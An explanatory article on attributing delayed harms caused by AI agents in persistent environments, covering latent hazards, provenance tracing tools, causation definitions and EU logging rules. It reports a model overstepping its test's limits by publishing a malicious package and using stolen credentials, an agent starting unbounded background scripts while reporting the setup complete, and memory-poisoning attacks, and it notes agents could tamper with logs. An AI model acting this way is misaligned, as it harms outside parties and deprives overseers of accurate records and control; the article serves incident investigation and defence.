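# Attributing delayed harms from AI agents that act in persistent environments

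## How an early action becomes a later harm

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks through actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and installing programs. Some of these actions leave something behind when the task is over, such as a scheduled job, a changed setting or a note in a memory file. What remains can be harmless for days or months until another action, often by a different agent, causes it to do damage. Attributing a delayed harm means working backwards from the damage to the actions that made it possible and determining what each contributed. People who do this draw on accident investigation, the theory of causation, negligence law, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards and penalties.

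Accident investigators have long looked for causes well upstream of the accident. A standard aviation scheme has four levels, from the unsafe act through its preconditions and supervision to the practices of the whole organisation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies this approach to AI agents. Its chain of causes starts with system factors (training, the developer's standing instructions, the code around the model), passes through contextual factors (the task, the tools, the available information) and ends with a cognitive error, meaning a misreading or bad decision by the agent, close to the incident. When the harm is delayed, the agent's decision and the damage are separated by a longer period in which nothing goes wrong and others act.

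Most delayed harms count as AI harms only under a wide definition. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. The definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is wider and includes events where an AI system leads to harm "directly or indirectly".

### A package on a public registry

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case that roughly fits this pattern. Anthropic had given its model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude found a document telling the fictional company's developers to install a Python package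 that did not exist. Claude then published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software.

The package caused harm only after other systems ran it. It was public for about an hour, during which 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One of them was the malware scanner of a real security company. When the scanner installed the package, the hidden code sent out the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into its infrastructure. Claude had not targeted this company and, as Anthropic put it, "did not even know the company existed" at the time of the upload. In a reassessment that September, Anthropic added that all 15 systems probably belonged to security vendors who install new packages to inspect them.

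In a run of 1,881 actions, the model settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69 and published the package around action 1,400. Despite this gap, the harm is in one respect easier to attribute than most, because a single agent acted throughout, it was still running when the outside systems picked up the package, and its own later actions caused much of the harm. Attribution is harder when the agent that prepared the harm has long since stopped.

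### The deleted-records example

In a hypothetical case, agent A is asked to free disk space on a company's server. On Monday it installs a nightly job that deletes old files from a shared folder. Reviewer C is responsible for checking new jobs but does not check this one. For the first three nights, the job deletes unwanted temporary files. On Thursday agent B moves old customer records into the folder. Moving a file normally leaves its modification date unchanged, so the records still count as old, and the job deletes them that night.

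The server is a *persistent environment*: a setting, such as a file system, a codebase or a shared memory, whose state outlasts the agent's task or session. From Monday on it contains a *latent hazard*, a state left by an action that does no harm yet but makes a later harm possible. B's move is the *trigger*, the later action or event that turns a latent hazard into harm. (One could also point to Thursday's run of the job, which does the actual deleting. But the job had run three times without damage, and what was new on Thursday was the contents of the folder.)

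A *trajectory* is the ordered sequence of states and actions in one run of one or more agents. Here it begins with the full disk on Monday morning, continues as A installs the job, which changes the server, and ends when the records are gone. The *trace* is the recorded part of the trajectory, which may leave out inputs, hidden state or later effects. The server's trace may well contain A's and B's commands but nothing about C, because a check that never happened isn't logged.

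In reinforcement learning, a *reward* is a number that scores what an agent has done, and an *episode* is the stretch of a trajectory over which the training process counts that reward. If A's episode ends on Monday, while the disk still has free space, the training process scores the installation as a success and doesn't count Thursday's loss. The people who design the training choose how far an episode should extend and how much to discount a late penalty.

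Finally, a *structural causal model* is a set of equations that fix each variable in terms of other variables and of chance. Investigators use it to compute what would have happened otherwise. Let A = 1 if agent A installs the job, B = 1 if agent B moves the records into the folder, C = 1 if the reviewer checks the job, and Y = 1 if the company loses the records. Assume that a check would have led to the job's removal. Then

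Y = A and B and (no check by C),

or, in arithmetic, Y = A × B × (1 − C). The three variables on the right can take eight combinations of values, and only one of them, A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, gives Y = 1. That is the combination that occurred. Change any one of the three and the records survive, so the equation alone offers no reason to single out A, B or C. (Cases with a second deletion job or some other back-up cause need more elaborate formal tests of causation.)

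The equation also doesn't represent the order of events. If the customer records had already been in the folder when A installed the job on Thursday, Y would have the same value, but A's action would be the trigger instead of the latent hazard. Whether something is a latent hazard depends on its place in the order of events, which an investigator has to get from the trajectory.

*Computer-use agents* operate a computer much as a person would, and *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examines how harmless-looking instructions lead them to cause damage. One cluster of 9 instruction changes, 10.3% of the total, consisted of phrases about durability, such as a request that something "resumes after reboot". Agents responded by creating endless loops, system services and scheduled jobs that persisted and used up resources. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes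 similar behavior in February 2026, when twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had their own storage, memory files, email and scheduled jobs. One researcher asked an agent to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and to watch whether it went stale. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. The harm in that study was wasted computing, on machines set up for the purpose with looser restrictions than the software's makers recommend.

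Deletion is also common among reported cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or exposed files. Overwriting and other writes made up 44%, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. These are shares of reported cases, not rates per task. The paper also finds that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a command does to the file system, which is more relevant to agent B.

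A latent hazard can also be text in an agent's own files. Some agents load files of memories and standing instructions into every new session, and can edit those files. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) studies how ordinary conversations, with no malicious software installed, gradually corrupt these files and steer what the agent does later. Its harm score weights the long-term memory and core instructions at 3, the file describing the agent's identity at 2, and the operational notes at 1. In these cases, the harm may come from many small changes that add up rather than from a single early action.

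### When the changed state changes the next action

In the deleted-records example, A's job changes the *consequence* of what B does. Moving old files into a shared folder is usually routine, but A's job makes it destructive. A changed environment can also affect how *likely* an agent is to do something risky. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, names this effect. It hypothesizes that over a long interaction, an agent's actions can move the system into a risky state, where the agent may become more likely to act riskily again.

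The paper frames the idea as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning. The model consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The first half of the hypothesis is that actions and transitions together lead into risky states. The second half is that the policy makes a risky action more likely in a risky state than in a safe one. Because the next state depends only on the present state and action, an early action can affect later events only through the state it leaves behind, which in the example is the job on the server.

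An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per step of taking a risky action in a safe state, and the first such action permanently puts the system in a risky state, where the chance rises to 10% per step. Over 50 steps, the expected number of risky actions is about 1.4, compared with 0.5 if the chance stayed at 1%. A safety test that always starts from a clean state and looks at one step would measure only the 1%. An investigator who treated each risky action as independent would overlook how much the first one contributed to the later ones.

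The paper tests the hypothesis in an experimental set-up modelled on traffic monitoring and reports that the amplification occurs in practice. One such set-up can establish that the effect exists, but not how large it is on a company's file server.

After the PyPI incident, Anthropic re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of the re-runs when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but in 40% when three turns of its own activity came between the reminder and the next action. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum. This evidence comes from within a single run, where the relevant state is the text in the model's input rather than an outside environment, so it is related to the workshop paper's effect but doesn't directly confirm it.

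Both effects could be present in the deleted-records case. B might have chosen the shared folder because A's job had kept so much space free there. B's action would then depend on A's, the structural causal model would need a second equation to express this, and A would contribute to the loss along two paths.

### What the answer is for

An investigator has no ranking of the candidates A, B and C. Which one to pick depends on how the investigator wants to use the answer, and there are at least three possible uses.

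An engineer repairing the system will look for the change that prevents the most future losses with the least effort. That is probably fixing C's check, since a working review would catch both A's job and later ones that other agents install. The best repair may not correspond to anyone's action. It could be a rule that files spend a month in a holding area before deletion. In the PyPI case, the obvious repair was to close the internet connection. Anthropic also listed better validation of network access, live monitoring, and a prompt that spelled out which systems were in scope.

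Training is more restricted because it can change only the agent being trained, which rules out changes to C or the holding area. If A is being trained, the action to discourage is installing a standing job where a single clean-up would have been enough. If the developer also trains B, it could penalise the move, but that action almost always turns out fine. In the PyPI case, Anthropic chose to target how the model got the package published. It judged that this conduct fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed about its environment, and promised more training on it.

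Accountability involves people and institutions, and Shapira and colleagues reserve the word "responsibility" for them. They leave open who is responsible when an agent discloses private emails: whoever asked for the emails, or whoever built the agent without adequate safeguards. In the deleted-records case, it might be C or the manager who let an agent install jobs without approval, depending on what each could have foreseen and was obliged to do. A party can also choose to accept responsibility for more than it caused. Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed to its incidents, including a misunderstanding with an outside partner, and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The partner's part in the misconfiguration was still a cause, even though Anthropic chose to answer for it.

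Anthropic's two accounts of the incidents show why these purposes should be kept separate. In July, the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its training to behave as intended. By September, it had concluded that the model showed biased reasoning and recklessness, but it still held that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as planned. The answer for repair was therefore unchanged, while the answer for training had changed considerably. Anyone who had treated the open connection as the only cause would have had no reason to look further. Ezell and colleagues accept that a factor can fit two of their categories, and they advise filing it under whichever one best helps to find an intervention.

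### What delay adds

All of this would be true of a harm that followed its cause within a second. Delay brings troubles of its own.

By Thursday night agent A has finished. Its session is closed, so nobody can interrupt it or have it undo the job, and its reward, if it was learning, is already settled. To find out why it acted, investigators can reconstruct the agent from a saved transcript, stop at a chosen point and question the model, but when Anthropic did this with the full transcript, the answers were unreliable. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers under ordinary questioning, and in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note. Anthropic also retracted part of its July account because it had based strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

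Between Monday and Thursday, other agents may have run hundreds of commands on the server. The command nearest the loss is B's, so B is the natural suspect. People misidentify causes even over short spans. Shapira and colleagues describe how two of their agents appeared to be stuck in an endless exchange of messages, until their owner panicked and took one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

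The trigger may also never come. If B puts the records somewhere else, A's job goes on deleting rubbish for years and A's action looks like good housekeeping. The OECD defines an *AI hazard* as something that could plausibly lead to an incident, so on Wednesday the server has a hazard but no incident. Suppose that on any given day there is a 2% chance that someone moves needed old files into the folder, independently of other days. The chance that 30 days pass without a loss is 0.98 to the power 30, or about 55%, so a training process that waited a month before scoring A would still reward the installation more often than not. Public collections of cases also tend to miss such hazards. The AI Incident Database, on which Hoffmann draws, includes near misses, but it depends on journalists, who have little reason to report a forgotten job that has never deleted anything important.

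The record of an agent's actions may also end before the harm occurs, or never reach the people who need it. The transcript of the PyPI incident ends where the session timed out, while the model was working on another malicious package. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic's initial search of 141,006 test runs missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which was not discovered until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Outside investigators usually have far less information. Ezell and colleagues point out that existing incident databases are voluntary and seldom include an agent's written reasoning or browsing history. They recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation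 and details of the agent's tools, and provide them when investigators ask.

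## Recording which action led to which later event

Even a complete log of what a company's agents do may not show which action caused a later loss. One entry shows that A installed a job on Monday, and another that some process deleted customer records on Thursday night. Unless the record also connects the two entries, an investigator has to guess whether the job caused the deletion. *Provenance* is a record of which action or data source produced a given file, message or event. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on provenance and models it as a graph. The nodes are items (files, tool outputs, memory entries) and steps (model calls, commands), and the links represent how one node bears on another.

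The survey distinguishes what influenced an agent's action from the evidence that supported it. A false note in the agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without giving any good reason for it. Someone investigating a harm needs to know what influenced each action, so a record that lists only the sources the agent cited is too narrow.

### What existing records show of a scheduled job

Linux usually schedules jobs with cron, a background program that starts with the machine, reads timetable files (crontabs) and launches each command when it is due. Suppose that on Monday A wrote a short deletion script and added a line to the crontab to run it every night. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the existing kinds of record using a similar case, in which an attacker has an agent install a harmful hourly job.

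The software around the model records an *application trace*, which contains prompts, responses and tool calls. A's trace shows the request to free disk space and ends with the command that installed the job. B's trace shows a routine file move. Neither trace contains the deletion, because cron launches the job without going through the agent software.

A *system call* is a program's request to the operating system's kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. A system-call log can therefore contain Thursday's deletion. Security analysts convert such logs into dependency graphs. *SoK* (Inam, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how analysts search these graphs backward from the damage to its causes, or forward from a suspect action to its effects. Searching backward from the lost records, an analyst would reach the nightly process, then the script, then A's process, which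 wrote the script. But A received its instructions over an encrypted connection, so the log doesn't contain them, and the graph shows A's whole session as a single node. If A handled forty requests on Monday, the analyst can't tell which of them led to the job.

A *process tree* shows which process started which. On Monday, A's process started a shell, the shell started the command that edited the crontab, and all of them exited. The process that deleted the records on Thursday descends from cron, which had been running since the machine started, so the tree does not connect that process to A.

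*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines records of an agent's exchanges with its model and records of what the agent's processes do. It collects both with eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel, and reads the exchanges in plain text. It uses three signals to link a model response to a later action: the acting process descends from the agent, the action follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and a filename, address or command from the response reappears in the action. In one test, where a web page had misled an agent into sending out a password file, AgentSight reduced 521 events to a chain of 37. Its average overhead on three programming tasks was 2.9%.

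This works well when the effect follows immediately. The process that does the deleting in A's job is outside the agent's process tree and first runs hours after A's response. Matching text might still have helped, since A's response contained the script's name, but AgentSight filters out events from unrelated processes before matching. A matching name would also be weak evidence, because someone could have replaced the file in the meantime.

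### Labels that stay on the files

AgentLoupe, the tool that Bao and colleagues built, attaches an identifier to the files themselves. In the deleted-records example it would work as follows.

1. A probe on the encryption library reads A's request to the model before encryption. Keywords near the start of the message mark it as a prompt, and the kernel program gives the sending thread a new identifier, say 101.
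2. When A's process starts another process, such as a shell, the new process inherits 101.
3. When a process with label 101 writes a file, AgentLoupe stores 101 against the file's *inode*, the file system's internal entry for that file. The script and the crontab now both have the label, and A's process can exit.
4. At night, cron opens the crontab and takes on 101. The shell that cron starts inherits it, and running the script passes it on once more.
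5. Files that the job writes and network connections that it opens receive 101 too.
6. A program outside the kernel groups all the events with label 101, and a language model reviews the group for signs of risk.

No step depends on how much time has passed or on whether A is still running. The link also depends on the identity of the file, so it can't arise just because two files have the same name.

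Bao and colleagues measured the cost with the coding agent Claude Code, averaging five runs per task. Studying a code repository took 4.5% longer with AgentLoupe than without any monitoring, writing code took 8.0% longer, and compiling a program took 7.7% longer. AgentSight added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on the same tasks. With label propagation switched off, AgentLoupe's figures were 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%, so most of the extra time goes into passing the labels on. (The negative figure presumably reflects variation between runs.)

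Two case studies test whether the labels correctly trace later events to the actions that caused them. In the scheduled-job attack, AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries over five model interactions and connected the job's later network activity to the request that had produced the script. In the other case, which resembles the corrupted memory files of the previous section, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file of standing instructions. A later, independent session loaded the file and followed the instruction. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries and linked the two sessions through the file.

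Two successes on attacks that the researchers staged themselves are thin evidence. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the false-positive and false-negative rates of label propagation "remain unquantified", so it is unknown how often AgentLoupe misses a link or records a false one on a busy server. They also leave a side-by-side comparison with AgentSight on such cases to future work, so their claim that AgentSight would miss both attacks rests on reasoning about its design. That reasoning is sound for a job that runs outside the process tree. The delay in the scheduled-job case was about an hour, but a hazard that lies dormant for months will probably outlast several restarts. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in kernel tables, which normally disappear when the machine restarts, and the paper doesn't discuss this.

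### When everything is linked to everything

A record can also contain too many links. An outside observer can't see which of a program's inputs led to which output, so a cautious analyst has to assume that every output depends on everything the program read before it. Inam and colleagues call the result *dependency explosion*. For example, suppose a file server handles 1,000 requests, each of which reads one file and writes another. At most 1,000 of the links from a read to a write are real, but the cautious assumption produces 500,500, because it links the first write to one read, the second to two, and so on.

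*HADES* (2024), a system for detecting attacks across a network, attributes this problem to long-running processes in particular and adds that it also occurs between machines when analysts treat every network connection as a link. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that the resulting graphs can exceed a million links, while managers of security products said an analyst should ideally get about 10 to 100.

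A common remedy is to split a long-running program into units of work. Inam and colleagues describe a tool that finds a program's main loop and marks the start of each pass through it. In the file-server case, this would reduce the 500,500 links to 1,000. Other methods follow individual pieces of data or also use the program's own log. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) concluded that the algorithms of its time could only reduce the problem, and that solving it required collecting finer-grained data.

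AgentLoupe treats each independent prompt as a unit of work. Labels pass only at specific events, such as when a process starts another one or opens a labelled file. A new prompt gets a new identifier with a cross-reference to the old one, and an older label can't overwrite a newer one. If B, working under label 205, opens A's script, labelled 101, just to look at it, B keeps 205 and the log records a link between the two labels. Without these rules, B would take on 101, and B's later actions would look like A's.

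Cron is a harder case, because it runs for months and launches everyone's jobs. If cron takes on label 101 when it reads A's line in the crontab, the backup job it starts a minute later could inherit 101. AgentLoupe users can reduce this noise by setting labels to expire, but a two-day limit would remove A's label before Thursday. Any rule that discards old links to keep the graph readable will tend to discard the links needed to trace a delayed harm.

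### The misattribution gap

A document in shared memory can cause harm much as a script on a disk can. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that wrote business reports using a shared document store. Someone had planted a misleading document in the store, and in later sessions it led the agents to include customer and patient identifiers that the rules required them to leave out. The researchers call the tendency to blame the model for such failures the *misattribution gap*.

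The researchers took 64 cases in which they knew the document had caused the harm, and ran the logs through three automated methods for finding the cause of an agent failure. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory. The third returned "memory ambiguous" every time. The paper's abstract reports that the attribution system attributed all 64 failures to the model, which is true of only one of the three methods. Because memory was at fault in every case, the test can't measure how often the methods would wrongly attribute a failure to memory.

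The explanation for the errors is still convincing. The store accepted the document without noting where it came from. When an agent retrieved it weeks later, it looked like any other company document, and the log showed an agent breaking a rule with no sign of outside interference. A badly trained model with a clean memory could have produced the same log. Retraining the model would then leave the document in place, and the harm would return. (A log analyst who lacks some of the agents' inputs has a similar handicap even when nobody has planted anything.)

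Labels help only if they last as long as the document does. Ahad and colleagues tested an existing defence that labels untrusted content but keeps the labels in the running session's memory. In 101 of 110 tests the label was gone by the next session, and the attack succeeded in all 101. They then stored the label with the document and removed certain instructions from labelled documents on retrieval, which blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. They acknowledge that if an agent summarises an outside document and saves the summary, the store still treats the summary as the company's own work. AgentLoupe's rule for files would in principle cover that case, because a process that opens a labelled file and writes a new one passes the label on, but this would produce many more labels.

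### What EU law requires

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their whole lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after sale, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include, among other things, the times of each use and the people who verified the results.

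This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products subject to the EU product laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

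Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that related duties did start on 2 August 2026. Providers must investigate the causes of serious incidents, and people affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation. For sixteen months, the law requires investigations without requiring the logs they would need. The logging duty will only partly close this gap when it takes effect. Mahale finds nothing in the Act that requires a record of which step inside a system led to a particular outcome, and the Commission's request for a technical standard on logging only refers back to Article 12. A draft standard, open for comment until August 2026, may be more specific, but such drafts aren't public.

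How long records are kept matters most when harm is delayed. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. With the 2% daily chance of a trigger assumed earlier, only about 2.5% of jobs like A's would not yet have triggered after six months. With a daily chance of 0.5%, the share would be about 40%, and a company could by then have lawfully deleted the record of who installed them. But an agent that tidies a company's file server is probably not a high-risk system, so the company in the example can largely choose what to record.

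### What must be on record by Monday night

Suppose the company notices the loss on Friday and an investigator works backward. The deletion event has to record both the process that deleted the records and the files it deleted. The process leads to A through label 101, and the files lead to B through label 205. An investigator with only the files' label would probably stop at B. Bao and colleagues list system calls for opening, writing and running files but not for deleting or renaming them, so AgentLoupe would probably need extra probes for this case.

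Tracing the deletion back to A depends on what the company stored on Monday. If A wrote a script, a label on the script is enough. If A put the whole deletion command into the crontab, the label is on a file that other agents also edit. If another agent then adds a harmless job on Wednesday, the crontab gets that agent's label, and Thursday's deletion appears to be its work. The company therefore needs to keep a copy of the exact line A added, with A's identifier and the time, separately from the crontab. Under Mahale's proposed specification, the record of every step contains the content of its inputs and outputs, or a cryptographic fingerprint of that content, which must remain retrievable. The inputs show whether someone asked A for a nightly job or only for a single clean-up.

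The specification also asks for the outside state that a tool read, together with the time of reading. For A, that means a listing of the shared folder on Monday. The listing settles whether the job was a latent hazard or, with customer records already in the folder, the trigger. Nobody can reconstruct it on Friday, because the job has been deleting files from the folder every night. (Replaying A's run would require more still, including the source of the model's random choices, which nobody can add afterwards.)

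C did not do the check, so these tools have no event to label. The company can detect the omission only if it recorded on Monday that a check was due, who was to do it and by when. On human oversight under the AI Act, IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, says that a named reviewer with a defined trigger for stepping in is evidence of control, but an organisation chart is not. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when the failure lies in delegation or oversight.

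A and B may also come from different suppliers, each with its own logs. Mahale proposes including a common key in all the logs, plus a document stating who holds which part. Without the key, the investigator has to match times and filenames.

The company should keep Monday's entry for as long as the job exists and for some time after, rather than for only six months after the installation. Keeping logs longer need not take much storage. On a set of public test data, Inam and colleagues combined log-reduction methods with ordinary compression and shrank the logs 185-fold, enough to fit six months of logs in the space of one day's. But they also found that the more aggressively a method pruned the logs, the harder it became to detect unusual activity, so compressing old entries is safer than deleting those that look redundant.

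An agent with permission to install system jobs may also have permission to edit the log or switch off the recorder. Wang and colleagues found few systems that report any protection against tampering, and no benchmark in their catalogue tests a provenance chain from end to end. One safeguard is to have agents sign the messages they exchange. A simpler one is to send each log entry, as soon as the system writes it, to a machine the agent cannot reach.

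## Testing whether an earlier action caused the harm

A good record can show that A's job deleted the records and that B had put them in the folder. It doesn't show what would have happened if A had acted differently, which most tests of causation depend on. The simplest is the but-for test, the standard one in law, under which an action caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. An action that passes is a *but-for cause*.

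In the deleted-records example, where Y = A × B × (1 − C), the records would have survived if any one of the three variables had been different, so A's job, B's move and C's missing check are all but-for causes. The model represents C's omission as a value, C = 0, just as it represents the actions of A and B. The three days between Monday and Thursday do not affect the test.

### A second deletion job

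Suppose another agent, D, installed an identical job on the same folder on Monday, and a check by C would have removed both. If the two jobs start at the same moment on Thursday night, and either alone would have deleted the records, philosophers call the case *overdetermination*. If A's job instead runs at 10 p.m. and D's at midnight, A's job deletes the records that D's would otherwise have deleted two hours later. This is called *preemption*.

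Either way, the company loses the records if at least one job exists, B moves the records and C doesn't check:

Y = (A or D) × B × (1 − C).

If A is set to 0, Y stays at 1 because D's job deletes the records, and if D is set to 0, A's job deletes them. By the but-for test, then, neither agent's action caused the loss, even though the records would have survived if neither agent had installed its job. B and C remain but-for causes. In the preemption version, one could make the test work by redefining the harm as a loss before 11 p.m., but the company doesn't care what time the records were lost.

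Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Most later work on AI agents uses the version in Halpern (2015), *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Let M be a structural causal model and u its context, the values of the background factors that the equations take as given. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be the event to explain, here Y = 1. Then X = x is an *actual cause* of φ if three conditions hold.

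1. AC1: X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
2. AC2: There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, φ would have been false if X had been x′ while W kept the values it really had.
3. AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 rules out things that never happened. AC2 is the but-for test, except that the investigator may hold other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. If W, the set of variables held fixed, is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so any but-for cause consisting of a single variable is also an actual cause. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

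In the original example, A, B and C are each actual causes, with no variables frozen. In the overdetermination version, freezing D at its actual value of 1 doesn't make A an actual cause, because D's job still deletes the records. The records survive only if A and D both change. The actual cause is therefore the pair "A = 1 and D = 1", and each job is *part of a cause* but not a cause by itself.

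The preemption version needs two more variables to express who got there first. Let P = 1 if A's job deletes the records and Q = 1 if D's job does:

P = A × B × (1 − C)
Q = D × B × (1 − C) × (1 − P)
Y = P or Q

In fact, P was 1 and Q was 0. If we freeze Q at 0 and set A to 0, neither job deletes the records and Y = 0, so A's installation is an actual cause. D fails this test because setting D to 0 leaves P at 1, whichever variables are frozen.

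| | A's job only | Both jobs at once | D's job two hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single but-for causes | A, B, C | B, C | B, C |
| Actual causes (modified definition) | A, B, C | B, C, and A with D jointly | A, B, C |

The conclusion about A now depends on Q = 0, meaning that D's job deleted nothing. An investigator can establish this only if there is a record of which process removed each file.

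The 2001 definition let investigators freeze variables at values they never had, so it could count a hazard as a cause even if nothing triggered it. In an example by Hopkins and Pearl, one gunman shoots a prisoner dead while a second gun, loaded by somebody else, stays unfired. The 2001 definition makes the loading a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if the second gun had been fired and the first had not. The server case would be similar if B had left the records alone and an employee had deleted them by hand. The 2001 definition would still count A's job as a cause, even though nothing triggered it. The modified definition would not, because it doesn't let investigators suppose an action that B never took.

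Some delayed harms, such as the gradual corruption of an agent's memory files, build up from many contributions. Halpern's example of a polluted river is similar. One company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, neither company is a cause by itself, but the two together are. If it takes 80, the larger polluter is the sole cause, although courts would typically want to count the smaller one as contributing. Halpern would leave that to a separate measure of blame.

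### When later agents respond to earlier ones

In the example so far, B would have moved the records whatever A did. But agents that share a server often react to what they find there, so changing one agent's action while holding another's fixed can produce a sequence of events that could not have occurred.

Halpern discusses a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote is removed, the victim dies, so by this test the bodyguard's action is an actual cause of the survival. Most people would disagree, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern therefore admits a hypothetical scenario only if it is at least as normal as what happened. This rules out the scenario in which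 the assassin poisons coffee without an antidote, because it contradicts the story.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives a variant that this reply doesn't solve. The bodyguard puts the antidote in either the water or the wine. The assassin, who in this version wants the victim dead, watches and poisons the other drink. The antidote goes into the water, the poison goes into the wine, and the victim dies. If the poison is held fixed in the wine and the antidote is moved there too, the victim lives, so by the modified definition the bodyguard's choice of drink caused the death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. If scenarios with the poison and antidote in the same drink are ruled out as abnormal, the bodyguard's choice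 no longer counts as a cause, but neither does the assassin's, which leaves the death without any cause.

The same thing can happen on the server. Suppose that A could have put its job on either of two folders, and that B always moves records to the one with more free space, which is the one A's job keeps clear. Freeze B's move to the shared folder, shift the job to the other one, and the records survive. The modified definition makes A's choice of folder a cause, although B would have followed the job wherever it went. (Installing a job at all is another matter. With no job anywhere, the records would have been safe in either folder.)

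Agents that keep trying also cause problems for the plain but-for test. Suppose A checks the disk daily and would have installed the job on Tuesday if it hadn't done so on Monday. Cancelling Monday's installation would then not be enough to save the records. Saving them would also require stopping A from installing the job on Tuesday, so the but-for cause on A's side consists of both its installing the job on Monday and its not installing it on Tuesday. This result is counterintuitive because A's inaction on Tuesday hardly helped to cause the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues find the same result counterintuitive in a story about an assassin who would have tried again.

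Their own definition uses a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, a Markov decision process with several agents, each of which sees only part of the state. An agent's *information state* is the information it uses to choose an action. The investigator looks for a smallest set of actions that would have averted the outcome if changed, while the agents' policies determine all other actions. An action in this set belongs to the cause if its agent would have had the same information state in the altered history. Otherwise, the action is only a contingency, a condition under which changing the rest of the set would have averted the outcome.

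In the retry case, A would have found no job on Tuesday without Monday's installation, so Tuesday's inaction becomes a contingency and Monday's installation is the cause. In the two-folder case, changing B's move alone saves the records, so A's choice of folder isn't in any smallest set of changes that would save them.

The definition guarantees *counterfactual eligibility*, meaning an action can be part of a cause only if its agent's information state is the same in the actual and the altered history. It also guarantees *actual cause-witness minimality*, meaning no smaller selection from the cause and its contingencies together would also work. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition requires minimality only of the cause, which is why it admits the bodyguard's choice of drink.

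This gain has a drawback for delayed harms, because the definition covers only agents' actions and a scheduled job running at midnight isn't one. In the preemption version, an investigator therefore can't hold fixed the fact that D's job deleted nothing. If D acted independently of A, the smallest set is A and D together, and the definition treats the two jobs alike.

To see how often the definitions go wrong by these standards, Triantafyllou and colleagues used Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. For each hand size from four to eight cards, they simulated games between two teams of two players and collected 50 that one team failed to win. A program then searched for the bids that caused the failure. Even one simple five-card game, a 0–0 draw, had 19 pairs of causes and contingencies, each a minimal way the team could have won.

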